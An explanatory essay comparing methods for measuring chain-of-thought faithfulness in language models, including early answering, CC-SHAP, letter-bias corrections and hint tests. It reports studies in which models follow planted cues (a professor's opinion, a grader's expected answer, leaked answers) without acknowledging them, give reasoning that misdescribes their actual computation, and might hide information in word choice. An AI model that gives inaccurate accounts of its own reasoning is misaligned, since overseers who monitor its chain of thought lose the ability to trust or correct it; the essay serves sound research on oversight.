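# Can disagreeing tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness be reconciled into one measure?

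## What does it mean for a chain of thought to be faithful?

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) ran the language model Falcon-40b through the early-answering test, which cuts a model's written reasoning short and checks whether the answer changes. Only 1% of the model's explanations counted as faithful. They also scored it on the same task with their own measure, CC-SHAP, which measures how similarly the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, on a scale from -1 to 1. Falcon-40b scored 0.15, which they class as high, and only one of the other ten models scored higher.

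A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it gives its answer. Users can ask for it with an instruction such as "think step by step", and some models produce it unprompted because of their training. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model will typically write that it needs the third side, apply Pythagoras to get 25 + 144 = 169, take the square root to get 13 cm, and add the three sides to get 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared answers with and without a CoT on eight multiple-choice tasks. With a CoT, accuracy rose from 28% to 43% on algebra word problems but fell from 71% to 66% on a text-completion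 task.

The text also looks like a record of how the model worked, and many people use it as one. Barez's team collected 1,000 papers on CoT from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o sort them by how much weight they put on the reasoning text. In 21.7% of them, the central claims depended on the text reflecting the model's real computation. That includes 3.1% that relied on it for safety purposes, such as human oversight or detecting deception. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, point out that this kind of monitoring works only if the text reflects the computation behind the answer. Published figures on faithfulness therefore matter to the debate about whether to rely on it. Many of those figures come from hint tests, which plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues cite mention rates of about 25% for Claude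 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025, as evidence that a CoT often omits what drove the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a missing mention does not prove the reasoning unfaithful. The two groups disagree partly about what "faithful" means.

### Faithful, plausible, correct, complete

The usual definition, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), is that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". It was meant for explanation methods in general, including heat maps that mark the important words in an input, and later researchers applied it to CoT. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation loses information because it only approximates the model's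 reasoning, so a critic who looks long enough will find some input where the two differ. They thought it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasons. If the explanation is convincing but misstates those reasons, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

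Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Suppose a model finds the third side of the triangle by adding the legs, gets 17 cm, and writes exactly that. Its CoT is faithful even though its geometry is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, found the opposite case by tracing the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model solved 36 + 59 partly with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying, which is a correct way to add but a poor description of what it had done.

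Researchers have sometimes included correctness in the definition of faithfulness. A July 2025 version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* required a faithful explanation to be both "procedurally correct" and accurate about the model's decision process. The 2026 version no longer strictly requires procedural correctness, because the model itself can reason incorrectly, but it still lists soundness among four properties that it calls jointly necessary. The relaxed position fits Jacovi and Goldberg better, since they want explanations of a model's wrong predictions as much as of its right ones.

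Completeness, meaning that the explanation mentions every factor that mattered, is harder to separate from faithfulness. Suppose the model both calculates the hypotenuse and recognises 5, 12, 13 as a familiar set of numbers, and both contribute to its answer. A CoT that gives only the calculation is accurate but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava argue that some omission is unavoidable, because a transformer (the type of network behind these models) computes in many parts at once, while text is sequential. On their view, hint tests often count incomplete CoTs as unfaithful. Barez and colleagues also accept that a CoT need not match the internal computation piece by piece, but they require it to identify all causally important factors.

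The disagreement is therefore about which omissions make a chain of thought unfaithful. A hint that flips the answer is hard to dismiss as a detail. For someone monitoring a model for illegitimate influences, leaving out the hint is the failure that matters, whether or not it is called unfaithfulness. A researcher who wants to know whether the model really used the steps it wrote has less reason to treat the omission as decisive.

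### Two paths from the prompt to the answer

Jia and colleagues divide a piece of model reasoning into the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. The model writes C given P, then produces A given both P and C. The prompt can therefore influence the answer in two ways, either through the written reasoning (the mediated path, P→C→A) or without passing through it (the direct path, P→A).

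Adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle prompt could influence the model's answer directly or through its written reasoning. If the reasoning still arrives at 30 cm but the model answers 32, the line acted on the direct path. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that the model instead copies the false sum into its last step and answers 32 without mentioning where the sum came from. In that case the influence went through the text, and a reader can see the bad step but not its source.

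These are different kinds of failure, and researchers have studied them separately. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes work on whether the CoT as a whole mediates the answer from work on whether it discloses what in the prompt influenced the answer. The model that copies the false sum does well on mediation but badly on disclosure.

Jia and colleagues turn the two-path picture into three requirements:

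- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the condition holds when someone who reads only the reasoning can tell what the answer will be.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Once the reasoning is known, the prompt should reveal almost nothing further about the answer.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

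They hold that a faithful CoT needs all three and that none implies the others. Their "completeness" is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. The copied sum can satisfy it because the text contains the 32 that determines the answer, even though the reader never learns about the line in the prompt.

Both paths can operate at once. Zaman and Srivastava measured them separately in three small models, using prompts with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" and examining reasoning that did not mention the hint. To measure the direct path, they added the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written without it, then recorded the change in the probability of the hinted answer. To measure the mediated path, they removed the hint and inserted the reasoning the model had written with the hint present. That reasoning alone had a statistically significant effect for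 every model and task with this hint. The direct path was stronger for gemma-3-4b-it on two of three tasks, while the mediated path was stronger for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two of three. However, the judge model that decided whether a text mentioned the hint caught only 31% of real mentions, so some of the reasoning classified as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it.

Because of the direct path, reasoning that comes before the answer need not cause it. The model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of C, and its internal state may already determine the answer at that point. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when the model produces it after the conclusion is settled.

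Post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate. Suppose a model solves the triangle problem internally, by Pythagoras and addition, before it writes anything, and then writes down those same steps. Deleting the text would leave the answer at 30 cm, but the text accurately describes how the model got there. Now suppose the model remembers the answer from its training data and writes the identical derivation. Deleting the text would still leave the answer unchanged, but the derivation would no longer describe how the model got it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. A model might, for instance, encode information in its choice of words that no human reader would notice. They claim only that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful when it is not post-hoc.

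### Why there is no ground truth

Distinguishing the model that calculated from the model that remembered would require comparing the text with the reasoning inside the model, and nobody can yet read that reasoning off the weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up the model). Tracing work like that on 36 + 59 gives a partial view of one model on one kind of problem. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that even with a full view of the internals, it is unclear how much the weights that produce the answer could differ from those that produce the explanation before the explanation stopped being faithful.

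Human judges can rate an explanation's plausibility but not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human-written reference answers has a similar flaw, since it rewards the model for reasoning as people think it should.

Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations than without them does not help establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlights of meaningful words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with the model's reasoning.

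Researchers have therefore tested for properties they think a faithful explanation should have. This approach is older than CoT. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) traces it to earlier work on feature attribution, which scores parts of the input by importance. Researchers removed the supposedly important parts and checked whether the prediction changed. The paper places the tests of Lanham and colleagues in the same tradition and treats such self-consistency checks as a way to measure faithfulness.

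Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether the explanation corresponds to the internal process that produced the answer. They call this property self-consistency and consider it "necessary, but not sufficient" for faithfulness, because different internal processes could produce an answer and an explanation that happen to agree. A model may also pass a test only because nobody has yet found the change to the input that would expose a contradiction. They think CC-SHAP gets closer to the model's internals than the other tests but still measures self-consistency.

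Self-consistency seems to us logically insufficient for faithfulness, but the claim that it is necessary is more doubtful.

Parcalabescu and Frank remark that a model could use the same parameters while giving contradictory answers, though they do not question necessity. Tests that edit the input have a further problem, because the model may reason differently about the edited prompt. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, the developers of one such test acknowledge as a limitation that inserting words can shift the model's focus to other parts of the input. An explanation that cites those parts and ignores the inserted words could then be accurate, and the test would still mark it unfaithful. The model that solves the triangle internally and then writes down its real steps would likewise fail the early-answering test.

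Tests can fail faithful explanations and pass unfaithful ones, so neither Falcon-40b's 1% on early answering nor its CC-SHAP score of 0.15 is enough to determine whether its explanations are faithful. If every test checked a strictly necessary condition, the 1% would show that nearly all of them were unfaithful, whatever the CC-SHAP score.

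## How do the early-answering test and CC-SHAP reach their scores?

Both methods remove part of the model's input and record the effect on its output. The early-answering test removes part of the reasoning. CC-SHAP leaves the reasoning whole and hides parts of the prompt to estimate how much each part contributed to the answer and to the explanation.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at Anthropic, introduced early answering in 2023 as one of four corruption tests, which tamper with the chain of thought. They ran most of their experiments on an unnamed 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to act as a helpful assistant. The eight tasks ranged from primary-school science to logic questions from the Chinese civil service examination. For each question, the researchers sampled 100 chains of thought, with enough randomness to make them differ. After each one,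 they added a fixed request for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability the model gave each option.

Suppose the model gets the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm again, this time with a list of possible perimeters, and writes four sentences: it needs the third side, the square of that side is 169 by Pythagoras, the square root is 13, and the perimeter is therefore 30 cm. (The texts in the study averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six.) The researcher then asks for the answer five times, showing the model no reasoning at first, then the first sentence, the first two, the first three, and finally the whole text. Each answer counts as a match if it agrees with the one the model gave after the whole text, whether or not that one was right.

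If the model picks 30 cm when given none of the reasoning, and gives the same answer at every later cutoff, the written steps did not affect its answer. Lanham and colleagues take this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. If the model gives other answers until the third or fourth sentence is included, it was still relying on the text.

One chain of thought gives only a handful of matches and mismatches, so they pool many of them and plot the share of matches against the fraction of the reasoning that the model was allowed to see. The area over the curve (AOC) is the space between this line and the top of the graph. If m(x) is the share of matches when the model sees a fraction x of its reasoning, then

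AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ m(x) dx.

Suppose the shares at the five cuts are 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Joining the points with straight lines (the trapezoid rule) gives four strips, each 0.25 wide, and the area under the line is

0.25 × (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95) = 0.70.

The AOC is then 0.30. This means that stopping the model at a random point in its reasoning would give a different answer from the final one roughly 30% of the time. A score of 0 would mean that cutting the reasoning short never changed the answer.

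Lanham and colleagues do not state which rule they used to compute the area. The choice makes no difference in this example, because the plain average of the five shares is also 0.70. If a second task had shares of 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, the trapezoid rule would again give an AOC of 0.30, but the plain average would give 0.28. That gap of 0.02 is as large as the lowest score in their study. Anyone who compares AOCs from two papers should check that both used the same rule.

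The two invented tasks also have the same AOC for different reasons. In the first, the final sentence changes the answer in 10% of cases, and the earlier sentences account for most of the changes. In the second, the final sentence changes the answer in 30% of cases. Lanham and colleagues report that the model almost always states its answer in the last steps of its reasoning. A large effect from the final sentence may therefore show only that the model repeats the answer it has just written, and is little evidence of whether it used the earlier steps.

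The early-answering test's score for a task is the average of the AOCs for each length of reasoning, weighted by how common each length is. For example, if three quarters of the texts have four sentences, with an AOC of 0.30 for that group, and the rest have five sentences, with an AOC of 0.20, the task scores 0.275.

### Mistakes, filler and paraphrase

In Adding Mistakes, a second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error. The original model then continues from the altered sentence and answers again. In the triangle problem, the second model might change 169 to 196, and an original model that follows its own text would then write 14 cm for the third side and 31 cm for the perimeter. Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80% of the inserted mistakes plausible. They also scored this test with an AOC, because a model whose answer changes is probably not ignoring what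 it wrote.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. In the example Lanham and colleagues print, 30% of a fictional population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must choose the share of the whole population that has at least four. The correct option is 7.2%. The helper changed 24% to 20%, and the model carried the error forward to 6%. Since 6% was not an option, the model chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the nearest option, but 7.2% is nearer to 6%. If the model had chosen 7.2%, its answer would have stayed the same, and the test would have counted the reasoning as ignored even though the model had followed the mistake.

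The Filler Tokens test replaces the entire chain of thought with a row of dots. Each additional token, a word or word fragment that the model reads or writes, gives the model more computation before it has to answer. Reasoning might help only because of this extra computation, in which case the content of the written steps would not matter. The rows ranged from no dots to the length of the longest chain of thought sampled for the question. They did not raise accuracy on any task, and on two tasks long rows lowered it slightly. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the extra computation alone does not explain the benefit of reasoning for this model.

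The paraphrasing test checks whether a model could be hiding information in its choice of words. A helper model rewords the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the original model continues from the reworded text. The helper rewords only the beginning because a full rewording would keep the stated answer, which the original model would then repeat. If the exact wording carried hidden information, rewording should remove it and accuracy should fall, but accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks.

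Lanham and colleagues thus judged Filler Tokens and Paraphrasing mainly by accuracy, and used them to explain why reasoning helps. Later researchers turned them into tests of individual explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank mark every explanation as pass or fail on each of the four tests and report the percentage that pass. An explanation passes Early Answering, Adding Mistakes and Filler Tokens if the answer changes. It passes Paraphrasing if the answer stays the same, since a new wording with the same meaning should not matter. On one of their tasks, GPT-2, a small 2019 model whose answers hardly react to any edit, therefore scores 0% on the first three tests and 100% on Paraphrasing. Zaman and Srivastava also apply Filler Tokens to individual explanations, excluding any chain of thought that is empty or degenerate.

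The 1% for Falcon-40b is a pass rate of this kind. It means that the model's answer changed in one example out of 100, not that its AOC was 0.01. The tests also cut the text differently. Lanham and colleagues averaged over cuts after every sentence, whereas a single cut decides the result in an example that Parcalabescu and Frank print. LLaMA2-13b-chat has to say which of two statements goes against common sense, that lobsters live in the ocean or that they live in the mountains. It discusses the ocean first and the mountains second, and chooses the mountains. When they cut its text off in the middle of a sentence about the ocean, it chooses the ocean, and they count the explanation as faithful because the answer changed. But the model may have chosen the ocean only because the shortened text hadn't mentioned the other statement.

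### What the original scores show

The scores varied a great deal from task to task:

| Task | Early Answering (AOC) | Adding Mistakes (AOC) | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Change with reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | +3.8 |
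| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (primary-school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | +0.8 |

The two tests rank the tasks in nearly the same order, which is some evidence that they measure the same thing. Adding Mistakes gives the higher score on every task. Part of the difference may come from the procedure, because the model writes a new continuation after the inserted mistake, and this would sometimes lead to a different answer even if no mistake had been inserted.

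An AOC averages over all the cuts, so it understates how often the reasoning as a whole changes the answer. The answer with the full reasoning differed from the answer with no reasoning more than 60% of the time on AQuA, and less than 10% of the time on the three lowest-scoring tasks.

The score on ARC Easy had to be low. The model answered about 96% of the questions correctly without reasoning and about 96% with it. Even if it never missed the same question both times, it would have been right both times on 92% of them. Each question has only one right answer, so at most 8% of the model's answers could have changed. A low score on an easy task therefore mostly reflects how often the model can answer correctly without reasoning.

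On harder tasks, accuracy sets no such limit, and the score is less predictable. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, yet reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point. The reasoning changed many answers, but it must have corrected only slightly more than it made wrong. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy, yet the AOC was higher than on four tasks where reasoning helped. Lanham and colleagues infer that a chain of thought can be faithful even when it does not improve performance.

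Parcalabescu and Frank draw a less favourable conclusion from the same small gains in accuracy. They argue that the corruption tests assume the model needs its chain of thought to answer correctly. If it can answer directly from the question alone, ignoring a mistake in the chain of thought may just mean that it relied more on the question.

Lanham and colleagues describe each of their tests as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and do not claim that any single test can establish that a chain of thought is faithful. They had no ground truth to check the results against, so they could not say how to weight the tests relative to one another.

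### Correcting for a favourite letter

Lanham and colleagues also asked whether larger models reason less faithfully. Cutting the reasoning at every point for every model would have taken too much computing, so they only compared each model's answer with no reasoning to its answer with all of it. They considered this a good stand-in for the full tests because it predicted how the tasks ranked on them. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On six of them, the 13-billion model changed its answer more often than any other size. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, answers changed less often as the models grew and as the sums became easier. They suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might do better with a model less capable than the best one available.

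Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this experiment on three families of openly available models. They suspected that very small models can look unfaithful because they cannot do the task. Such a model may always choose the option labelled A, and so give the same answer with and without reasoning. The measure then counts all its explanations as unfaithful.

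Their smallest model, a 70-million-parameter Pythia, behaved almost exactly like this. On ARC Easy it gave the same answer with and without reasoning on all 500 questions, and it was right on 23% of them, no better than guessing. When they ordered the options differently in the two conditions, agreement fell from 100% to 25%, the rate expected by chance with four options. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, agreement fell only from 92% to 89%, because it was choosing answers by their content.

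Their main correction keeps the order of the options fixed and divides by a measure of letter bias. It has three steps:

- U is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning.
- N is the share of questions on which the model, answering twice without reasoning, picks the same letter before and after a random shuffle of the options.
- Normalised unfaithfulness is U / N.

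A model that always chooses A has U = 1 and N = 1, so it scores 1, which means its answers agree exactly as often as its preference for a letter would produce. A model that knows every answer also has U = 1, but randomly shuffling four options leaves the right answer at the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so its N is about 0.25 and it scores about 4.

Bentham and colleagues report that the small models' high unfaithfulness drops after this correction. N is never more than 1, so dividing by it cannot lower a score in absolute terms, and the drop is presumably relative to the more capable models. In the Pythia family, unfaithfulness had followed a V-shaped curve, high at both ends and low in the middle, with the small models forming one arm. The correction made that V much shallower. The trend among the more capable models remained, and the larger Llama 2 models looked less faithful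 than the smaller ones both with and without the correction.

Accuracy also explained much more of the variation in unfaithfulness between models and tasks after the correction (R² = 0.740) than before it (R² = 0.025), with higher accuracy accompanying higher unfaithfulness. When Bentham and colleagues instead shuffled the options between the two conditions, R² rose to 0.862. They conclude that a score so closely correlated with accuracy is a poor measure of faithfulness, and they reject the idea that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful. They suggest that larger models may already store the information from the reasoning steps in their weights, and so be able to use it without writing it out.

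Part of this correlation was inevitable. Two correct answers to the same question always agree, so U rises with accuracy once letter bias is removed. As the example of the all-knowing model above shows, N also falls as accuracy rises, which raises the corrected score further. The measure is still flawed, because comparing answers with and without reasoning will make strong models look unfaithful on questions they can answer easily, however they reason. The same problem affects the first cut of the early-answering test and, to a lesser degree, the later cuts.

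Some direct evidence also counts against treating accuracy as a sign of unfaithfulness. In the annotated data that *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) analysed, 69% of the unfaithful reasoning came with wrong answers. This does not directly contradict the finding of Bentham and colleagues, who compared models and tasks rather than individual answers. Together, however, the two findings make it hard to treat a high rate of unchanged answers as a count of unfaithful explanations.

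The correction covers only the comparison between no reasoning and full reasoning. A preference for one letter would also inflate agreement at all the other cuts, but Bentham and colleagues do not offer a corrected AOC.

### From Shapley values to CC-SHAP

CC-SHAP is instead based on Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that if an explanation is faithful, the parts of the prompt that mattered for the answer should also have mattered for the explanation. If "5" and "12" determined the answer to the triangle question but the explanation came mostly from the word "perimeter", the explanation would seem unfaithful. To check this, they need to measure how much each input token contributed to each output.

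CC-SHAP uses Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the tokens of the prompt, and the payout is the probability that the model gives to a particular output token. The researcher hides some of the input tokens and measures how the probability changes when one more token becomes visible. Because a token's effect depends on which others are already visible, its Shapley value averages that effect over all possible sets of other visible tokens.

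Suppose only two tokens matter in the triangle question, "5" and "12". With both hidden, the model gives the answer 30 a probability of 0.2. With only "5" visible it gives 0.3, with only "12" visible 0.5, and with both visible 0.9. Revealing "5" raises the probability by 0.1 if it is revealed first and by 0.4 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Revealing "12" raises it by 0.3 or 0.6, so its value is 0.45. The two values add up to 0.70, which is the difference between the probability with both tokens visible and the probability with both hidden.

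For a prompt of N tokens, the value of token j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of tokens that does not include j, and |S| is the number of tokens in the set. val(S) is the probability of the output token when the model sees only the tokens in S. The second bracket is the change that j brings about, and the first is the weight that makes the sum a fair average. (The formula that Parcalabescu and Frank print lacks a factor of 1/N. This has no effect on CC-SHAP, because the factor cancels in the next step but one.)

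This formula was chosen because it guarantees three properties. The values add up to the total effect of the prompt, as in the example. Two tokens that contribute equally get equal values, and a token that never changes anything gets zero.

The number of possible sets of tokens doubles with each additional token, so a 30-token prompt has more than a billion. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore estimate the values from a random sample of 2p + 1 sets, where p is the number of tokens they hide in turn, which makes 61 sets for 30 tokens. The results are approximations, and the error for any single explanation could be considerable, even if it evens out when they average over 100 examples. The model also has to respond to prompts with missing tokens, which are unlike anything a user would normally type. Parcalabescu and Frank count it as an advantage that their method needs no specially written edits.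 This avoids badly chosen edits, but masking also changes the input.

**Contribution ratios.** Shapley values for different outputs are not directly comparable. A token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.9 leaves more to share out than one it predicts with 0.1. The request for an explanation also adds instructions to the prompt that were not there when the model gave its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank keep only the tokens of the original question and divide each value by the sum of the absolute values:

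rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|.

The ratios lie between −1 and 1, and a negative ratio means that the token made the output less likely. In the two-token example, the values 0.25 and 0.45 become ratios of 0.36 and 0.64.

**Averaging over the output.** An answer may be a single token, but an explanation has dozens. They calculate a set of ratios for each of the T output tokens and take the mean for every input token:

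cⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ rⱼᵗ.

Every output token counts equally in this mean. In a derivation of the perimeter, words such as "the" and "so" affect the mean as much as 169 or 13.

**Comparison.** This leaves two lists of numbers over the same input tokens, one for the answer and one for the explanation. CC-SHAP is one minus the cosine distance between them, which is the same as their cosine similarity:

CC-SHAP = Σⱼ aⱼeⱼ / ( √Σⱼ aⱼ² × √Σⱼ eⱼ² ).

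Here aⱼ is token j's contribution to the answer and eⱼ is its contribution to the explanation. The score is 1 if one list of contributions is a positive multiple of the other, 0 if the two lists are orthogonal, and −1 if one is a negative multiple of the other.

Suppose a prompt has four tokens. Their ratios for the answer are (0.6, 0.3, −0.1, 0) and for the explanation (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.01 + 0 = 0.11. The square roots in the denominator are √0.46 ≈ 0.68 and √0.42 ≈ 0.65, and their product is about 0.44. CC-SHAP is therefore about 0.11 / 0.44 = 0.25.

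In this example, the fourth token had no influence on the answer but by far the largest influence on the explanation. Most people would say that the answer and the explanation relied on different things. Yet Parcalabescu and Frank mark averages of 0.10 and above as high, so a model whose explanations all looked like this one would count as highly self-consistent. By "high" they mean high compared with the other models they tested, many of which scored below zero, and Falcon-40b's 0.15 is high only in that sense.

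The CC-SHAP score also does not depend on what the explanation says, because the test only compares token contributions and never checks whether the text describes a line of reasoning. In the lobster example, Mistral-7b-chat gives the correct explanation that lobsters are marine animals and that the statement about the mountains must be the odd one, and it scores 0.053. GPT-2 produces a numbered list of repeated questions about what the problem and the solution are. The list never mentions lobsters, but it scores 0.425 because the prompt tokens that influenced it happened to resemble those that influenced GPT-2's answer.

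### Which answer does CC-SHAP trace?

A model that reasons before answering can give two answers, one straight from the question and one after the reasoning. Early answering compares the two. For CC-SHAP, the researcher has to pick one of them and measure how much each part of the prompt contributed to it.

The examples that Parcalabescu and Frank print suggest that the chain-of-thought version of CC-SHAP measures contributions to the answer the model gives without reasoning. In their plots of these contributions, the answer follows the question with no reasoning in between. In GPT-2's plot the answer is the mountains, but the model chooses the ocean after writing its chain of thought.

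If all the chain-of-thought scores were calculated this way, CC-SHAP compares the explanation with an answer that the model gave before it had any explanation to use. That may be a reasonable substitute when the reasoning doesn't change the answer, but when it does, the score concerns an answer that the model later changed. With the model that Lanham and colleagues tested, this would have happened on more than 60% of samples from AQuA, the task where that model's answers depended most on its reasoning.

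The alternative is to leave the reasoning in place and trace the answer that follows it back to the question's tokens. But the reasoning usually ends by stating the answer. Once "the perimeter is therefore 30 cm" is in the model's context, the model can copy the 30 with little use of the question. Suppose it gives 30 a probability of 0.990 with the question visible and 0.986 with the question hidden. The Shapley values of the question's tokens then add up to only 0.004, for example 0.003, 0.0015, −0.0005 and 0.

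Dividing by the sum of the absolute values, which is 0.005, turns these into 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 and 0. These ratios match the worked example, so the same explanation gives the same CC-SHAP score of 0.25. Contributions 160 times as large, from a model that depended heavily on the question, would also give that score. The division removes the size of the contributions, which is the only information that would distinguish a model that worked from the question from one that copied its own last line. Differences as small as 0.003 could also be random sampling errors, which the division would enlarge too.

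Parcalabescu and Frank note that explanation tokens to which the input contributed almost nothing could distort the average once their ratios are scaled up, and they added a check to catch them. They describe such tokens as very rare. That may be true of explanations, but tiny contributions from the input would be normal for an answer that follows a complete chain of thought. Tracing the answer without the reasoning avoids them, but that answer may not be the model's final one.

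Either way, the CC-SHAP score does not measure how the reasoning influences the answer. It compares the prompt P's effect on the answer A with its effect on the chain of thought C, and measures whether A and C draw on the same parts of P. Early answering tests whether A depends on C. Jia and colleagues set three requirements for a faithful chain of thought. Early answering bears on one of them, necessity, and CC-SHAP does not directly test any. The model that has memorized the perimeter from its training data may well need the "5" and the "12" both to recall the answer and to write its derivation, so it could get a high CC-SHAP score while failing early answering.

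## What do hint, counterfactual and unlearning tests measure?

Early answering and CC-SHAP give scores without anyone reading the reasoning. In hint and counterfactual tests, the researcher adds something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Faithfulness through Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR) removes a reasoning step from the model's weights and leaves the prompt unchanged.

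### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues to prompts, such as the user's opinion about the answer, and found that models followed these cues without mentioning them. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans applied the same idea to reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing.

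Chua and Evans asked a model a multiple-choice question without a cue and recorded its answer. They then repeated the question with an added line such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B", and kept the case only if the model switched to the suggested answer. A judge model read the reasoning and decided whether it acknowledged the cue's influence. The score is the share of switched cases in which the judge found such an acknowledgement.

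In one example, a model correctly identifies the Mississippian culture as the temple-mound builders, but switches to the Hohokam when told that a professor prefers that answer. One version of its reasoning favours Mississippian but defers to the professor. Another simply claims that the Hohokam built the mounds. Only the first version counts as faithful, because it suggests that the model would have answered differently without the cue. Reasoning that repeats the cue without suggesting this would not count.

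With the professor cue, DeepSeek-R1 passed in 59% of switched cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with the same base model. R1's rate fell to 34% when the cue was a long argument for one option and to 25% when a black square marked the option. It was 6% when the researchers inserted an answer as if the model had already given it, and close to zero when the user objected and asked "Are you sure?" A hint-test score therefore depends heavily on which cues the researchers choose.

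Models also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the cue. Chua and Evans report such changes on 1% to 5% of questions, compared with switches on roughly 10% to 30% when they added a cue. If a cue appears to move 10% of answers to B, but 2% would have moved there anyway, a fifth of the counted cases have nothing to do with the cue, and a faithful chain of thought would have no reason to mention it.

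Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, extended the test to six kinds of hint in 2025, using MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Barez and colleagues cite their figures of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six categories on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Models followed one of the five text hints in 10,276 cases and acknowledged it in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The sixth hint only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

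| Hint | Acknowledged when followed |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. The difference is weak evidence that the model improved, because Young worded the hints more explicitly, used a broader standard of acknowledgement, and may have tested an updated version of R1. The classification method also affects the rate. A second method gave 82.6% instead of 69.7% for the same 10,276 texts.

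The results also depend on which text the judge reads. In a cruder keyword count, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but final answers may omit the hint simply because they are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

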